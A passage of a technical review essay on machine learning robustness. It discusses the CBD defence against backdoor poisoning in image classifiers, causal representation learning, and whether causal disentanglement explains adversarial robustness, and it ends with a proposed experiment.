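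The classification loss also gives each image a weight. If the first network's loss on the image is $\ell_1$ and the second's is $\ell_2$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2}.$$

Suppose the first network has learned the trigger and has a loss of 0.01 on a poisoned image, while the second is still guessing among ten categories, with a loss of 2.3. The poisoned image gets a weight of about 0.004. A clean image on which both networks have a loss of 1.5 gets a weight of 0.5, so it counts more than a hundred times as much. Training therefore does little to teach the second network the trigger.

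### How well does CBD work?

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of each training set, using six attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and four on a 12-category subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives average poison success, then clean accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence | Best earlier defence | CBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.65% / 85.14% | 4.53% / 86.43% | 1.60% / 87.00% |
| Traffic signs | 99.69% / 96.33% | 3.42% / 94.94% | 1.82% / 95.17% |
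| ImageNet subset | 99.61% / 85.74% | 2.36% / 87.29% | 0.91% / 87.90% |

CBD lengthened training by only 11% to 17%. Even when half of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, it held the success rates of four attacks to between 1.47% and 8.75%. The worst result was for WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such triggers are harder for the first network to capture. They also concede that this network may learn some real features, which the second network then has to avoid.

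These results depend more on how fast the trigger is learned than on the graph. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves labels alone and chooses which pictures to alter because of their labels. The arrows should then run $Y \to B \to X$, and $B$ is no longer a confounder. Yet CBD reduced the one clean-label attack in the comparison to 0.25% on CIFAR-10, probably because its trigger was still easy to learn. (On traffic signs the same attack succeeded 5.41% of the time, and three earlier defences did slightly better.)

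An attacker who knows about CBD would want a trigger that the first network learns slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding noise of up to 8/255 to the poisoned images, chosen to keep the loss on those images high. The poison success rate for BadNets rose from 1.06% to 4.31%, and the rates for the other three attacks also stayed below 6%. But they explain that the noise probably stopped working when a new network was trained from different starting weights. If so, the attack never made the trigger slow to learn, and CBD's main assumption remains untested.

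Other attacks could break that assumption without any noise. Hou and colleagues found that a backdoor that shifts every label to the next category is not easy to learn, so CBD's first network would probably miss much of it. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) ran CBD as a baseline in their paper on *Mendata*, another training-data purifier, and placed it among methods that mostly work only against attacks that change labels and some simple clean-label attacks. Narcissus and Gradient Matching, the clean-label attacks against which PureGen did well, are more sophisticated.

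### Could a purifier make CBD worse?

CBD handles obvious triggers and PureGen handles faint ones, so using both seems attractive, but the order matters. If PureGen runs first and only weakens a trigger, the trigger becomes slower to learn. CBD's first network could then miss what remains, and the second network could learn it over a full training run. This is a realistic risk when poison is common, since PureGen's energy-based version did badly when 10% of the training set contained Narcissus triggers.

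Running CBD's first network on the original data avoids this problem. The images with the lowest loss would be the most likely to contain an obvious trigger, so the defender could discard them before purifying the rest. This would also discard some clean images that are easy to learn, and removing a trigger that the network learns slowly would still depend entirely on the purifier.

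## Are the learned representations causal, and is that why they resist perturbations?

The case for causal priors depends on what networks learn to represent. Behnam and Wang, for example, claim that robustness to attack emerges when a model faithfully captures how labels produce features. Evidence for such a claim would show that the factors a network learns match the real causes of the image and its label, that attacks barely move those factors, and that robustness falls when someone breaks the match but keeps the rest of the training the same. Breaking the match is the most informative test, because a network could learn causal factors but be robust for other reasons.

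### Why images alone do not reveal their causes

A representation is disentangled if each factor behind an image, such as the object's shape or the lighting, affects only its own part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

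Suppose that two independent factors, shape $z_1$ and lighting $z_2$, determine every image, and that each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

These numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and they determine $z_1$ and $z_2$. A generator that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$ can therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, even though each of its factors mixes shape and lighting equally. An algorithm given only the images cannot identify which pair is real. The theorem constructs infinitely many such mixtures for any set of independent factors with a probability density.

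Real data might still have structure that favours the right answer. To check, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets whose true factors were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick the good runs without knowing the true factors.

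Causal classifiers also learn from labels, but labels only partly solve the problem. Suppose content consists of $c_1$ and $c_2$, style is $s$, and all three are independent standard normal variables. If the label is the sign of $c_1+c_2$, it carries no information about $c_1-c_2$, so a model can mix $c_1-c_2$ with style and still fit the images and labels perfectly. This doesn't harm the classifier, which needs only the sum, but it means that a good fit doesn't show that the model's "content" is the real content.

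### Information that does identify the causes

Interventions can separate the real factors from the mixtures. When the shape is held fixed, $z_1$ stays constant across images while $u_1$ and $u_2$ both vary. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) proves that data from perfect interventions identify the hidden factors up to their order and scale. With imperfect interventions, each estimated factor may remain mixed with a few others. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that recovery is possible without restricting the form of the causal model or how the factors produce the data, but it requires two interventions on every hidden factor.

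Other theorems use several environments or paired images. *TRACE* (2026) recovers the hidden variables of a process over time if their behaviour varies enough between environments. In *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, Alimisis and Diou (2025) train a model on pictures taken before and after an action, such as opening a door, and represent the action by the difference between the two pictures' representations. This helped the model recognise actions on unfamiliar objects, but they didn't test it against adversarial attacks.

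CIFAR-10 contains only single labelled photographs, so it has no data of this kind. Adversarial training does create pairs of images, but an imperceptible perturbation is supposed to leave both content and style almost unchanged, so comparing the two images doesn't help to distinguish content from style.

Recovery can fail even with the right kind of data. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the theorems' assumptions usually hold only approximately in real data, and that some of the results fail under arbitrarily small violations of those assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three recovery methods on a tunnel with a coloured light, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The brightness of three colours and the angles of the two polarisers determine each picture,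 and none of the methods recovered these five settings consistently.

One method received 60,000 images, including 10,000 from an intervention on each setting. Its score for matching the true settings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. A simple network trained with the true settings could reliably predict them from the images, so the images did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues attribute the low score to noise in the real images, which the method assumes is absent.

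The scores can also mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) found that the kind of score used in the tunnel test can reach 0.97 for a representation that mixes its factors, if the true factors are strongly correlated. Another popular score stayed perfect after nine of ten factors had disappeared from the representation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) adds that a model can recover the right variables and still be wrong about the effects of intervening on them.

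### Does separating causes from confounders predict robustness?

Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary photographs, so *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) uses a weaker test. It takes four models that divide their internal signals into a causal part $C$ and a confounding part $S$, and tests whether models that separate the two better are also more robust.

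Two of the models, CAMA and CausalAdv, were described earlier with generative classifiers and causal training terms. CaaM uses attention to select causal features and treats the rest as confounders. DICE blanks out the pixels to which a reference classifier is most sensitive and treats what is left as the confounder. Ness and colleagues trained each of the four models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attacked each of the twelve resulting networks in seven ways.

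Their main measure was

$$\text{separation} = 1 - \mathrm{DC}(C,S).$$

The distance correlation DC is high when images with similar causal signals also have similar confounding signals, and zero only when the two signals are independent. Four other measures covered how strongly each signal is related to the image and how well a decoder can rebuild the image's pixels from that signal.

Better separation was associated with a smaller loss of accuracy under attack (correlation −0.82, p = 0.001) and a smaller proportional loss (−0.72). But its correlation with accuracy under attack itself (0.43) was not statistically significant. The table lists the results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in that order.

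| Model | Adversarial training? | Separation | Accuracy lost under attack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | No | 0.916 / 0.930 / 0.905 | 13.8 / 11.8 / 6.0 |
| CaaM | No | 0.016 / 0.064 / 0.315 | 81.3 / 79.1 / 53.0 |
| CausalAdv | Yes | 0.715 / 0.845 / 0.896 | 1.9 / 35.1 / 28.7 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.743 / 0.332 / 0.196 | 2.1 / 39.6 / 29.8 |

Much of the correlation comes from CaaM, which separates the signals worst and loses the most accuracy. But CaaM was designed to recognise objects in unusual settings, and it had no adversarial training. Without the three CaaM networks, the correlation weakens to about −0.48, which is not statistically significant with nine data points. CausalAdv and DICE make a fairer comparison because both use adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv separated the signals far better (0.896 against 0.196), but the two methods lost almost the same amount of accuracy.

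CAMA's small losses are also poor evidence. It classified only 15.2% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy averaged 23.3% under the seven attacks, whereas the CausalDiff paper reported 3.38% for CAMA under AutoAttack. The implementations differ, but stronger attacks would probably have made CAMA look much less robust here and weakened the correlation further.

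Separation doesn't show that the signals are causal, either. The mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, so they would get a perfect score for separation. A confounding signal that contains almost no information would also score well. This may have happened in CausalAdv, where the confounding signal scored at most 0.015 out of 1 for information about the pixels.

Ness and colleagues also tracked DICE during training on CIFAR-100. After a certain point, separation rose while accuracy under attack fell. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, but caution that four models and three simple datasets are too few to draw definite conclusions.

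Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, examined why a penalty meant to produce disentanglement can make a model robust. They attacked variational autoencoders by perturbing an image until the model reconstructed a different one, such as another person's face. Penalising dependence between the latent variables made these attacks much harder, but the improvement generally didn't come from better disentanglement. They argue that the penalty acts as a regulariser by making the encodings noisier and more overlapping, so nearby encodings have to produce similar images.

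### Orderly representations without a causal prior

Adversarial training alone can produce representations that attacks barely move. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took a network with representation $R$ and two unrelated images, $x_1$ and $x_2$. They then searched for the change to $x_1$ that would bring its representation closest to that of $x_2$:

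$$\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

With a normally trained network, the altered image had nearly the same representation as $x_2$ but still looked like $x_1$, whereas with an adversarially trained one it came to look like $x_2$. The robust representation is therefore approximately invertible, meaning that a picture's main features can be recovered from it. This worked even when the search started from random noise, and for kinds of object absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of the change, they couldn't get close to the robust representation of $x_2$ until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

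Changing images to maximise a single number in the robust network's representation produced patterns that people recognise, such as stripes. The same procedure on the normal network gave results that mostly looked meaningless.

None of this required a causal graph. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training itself as a prior, because it trains the network to ignore changes that people also ignore. But a prior about human perception is different from one about causes, since people recognise the pasture behind a cow as easily as the cow. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared the damage to accuracy. Networks trained against larger Euclidean perturbations were less sensitive to the object relative to the background. For perturbations limited per pixel, this was true on one of two datasets. So a network's representation can become easier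 to interpret while the network relies less on the object that makes the label correct.

Superposition offers another explanation that doesn't involve causes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarially trained models represent fewer features than normally trained ones, and that the features they drop interfere more with others. The remaining features don't have to be packed as closely together, whether or not they are causal.

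### A purifier leaves the classifier's representation alone

High robust accuracy shows even less about the representation when the system includes a purifier. If a purifier $T$ cleans each test image before the classifier computes $R$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the representation by roughly

$$J_R\, J_T\, \delta ,$$

where $J_T$ and $J_R$ are the matrices of derivatives of the purifier and the representation. Input purification reduces $J_T$ in some directions and leaves $R$ as it was. Adversarial training changes $R$ itself, through what Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification.

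Suppose a purifier shrinks a perturbation from 8/255 to 2/255, but the classifier behind it already fails at 1/255. The attack still succeeds, even though the purifier has removed three quarters of the perturbation. A robust representation would tolerate the remaining 2/255.

Cleaning the training data does affect $R$, because the classifier learns from the cleaned images, but it keeps out only the attacker's patterns.

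Researchers can find which part of a combined system makes it robust by removing the purifier and attacking the classifier alone. They should also remove any other test-time optimisation, since CausalDiff's encoder by itself scored 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### An experiment to separate causes from regularisation

To break the match between a network's representation and the true causes, an experiment has to change which factors the network learns to use. Scrambling a trained network's representation would not be a good way to do this, because it can leave the network's answers unchanged. For example, one classifier could use the sign of $z_1$, while another stores $u_1$ and $u_2$, whose sum always has the same sign as $z_1$, and uses the sign of $u_1+u_2$. The two would give the same answer to every image, attacked or not, even though only the first has a disentangled representation. Robustness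 therefore depends on which factors a network's answer depends on, and how the network arranges them cannot by itself make it robust.

Gorton and Lewis provide a model for such a test in their work on superposition. They made the features in their small models rarer or more common, which changed the amount of superposition, and then measured vulnerability. For causal priors, researchers could render pictures in which an object's shape determines the label and the background matches the label 90% of the time. All the networks would get the same adversarial training. Most would also get a penalty for representing two paired images differently, and only the choice of pairs would vary:

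- **Causal pairs** have the same shape on different backgrounds.
- **Neutral pairs** are two copies of a picture, one of them with random noise that changes the pixels as much as a new background would.
- **Wrong pairs** have different shapes on the same background.
- **No pairs**, as a baseline.

The researchers would adjust the penalty's strength until the causal and neutral networks had equal gaps between training and test accuracy, so that both were about equally regularised. If the causal network was still more robust, the choice of pairs would explain the extra robustness. If the two were equally robust, regularisation would be enough to explain the gain.

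The neutral pairs are important because wrong pairs could lower robustness simply by teaching the network something false. The closest existing test, which moved variables to the wrong place in CAMA's graph, had no such control.

The attacked test images should keep the 90% correlation between background and label. Otherwise the causal network would score higher just because it copes better with the new backgrounds. With the correlation intact, the network might even do worse than the baseline, as Moayeri and colleagues' experiment with tinted pictures suggests.

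The experiment should also vary the size of the features, with one version using bold shapes on faint backgrounds and another the reverse. In the earlier two-feature example, the causal classifier withstood the attack only when the causal feature was larger than the perturbation. If the benefit of causal pairs disappears when the shapes are faint, a causal prior protects a network only when the causal feature is hard to overwrite.

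Each version would need many random seeds, because the seed mattered so much in Locatello and colleagues' study. The researchers should also check what each network learned by changing one factor at a time in the renderer and measuring how the representation responds. This is safer than relying on a single disentanglement score. The light tunnel would allow a similar comparison with a real camera, because its operators can set each cause separately.
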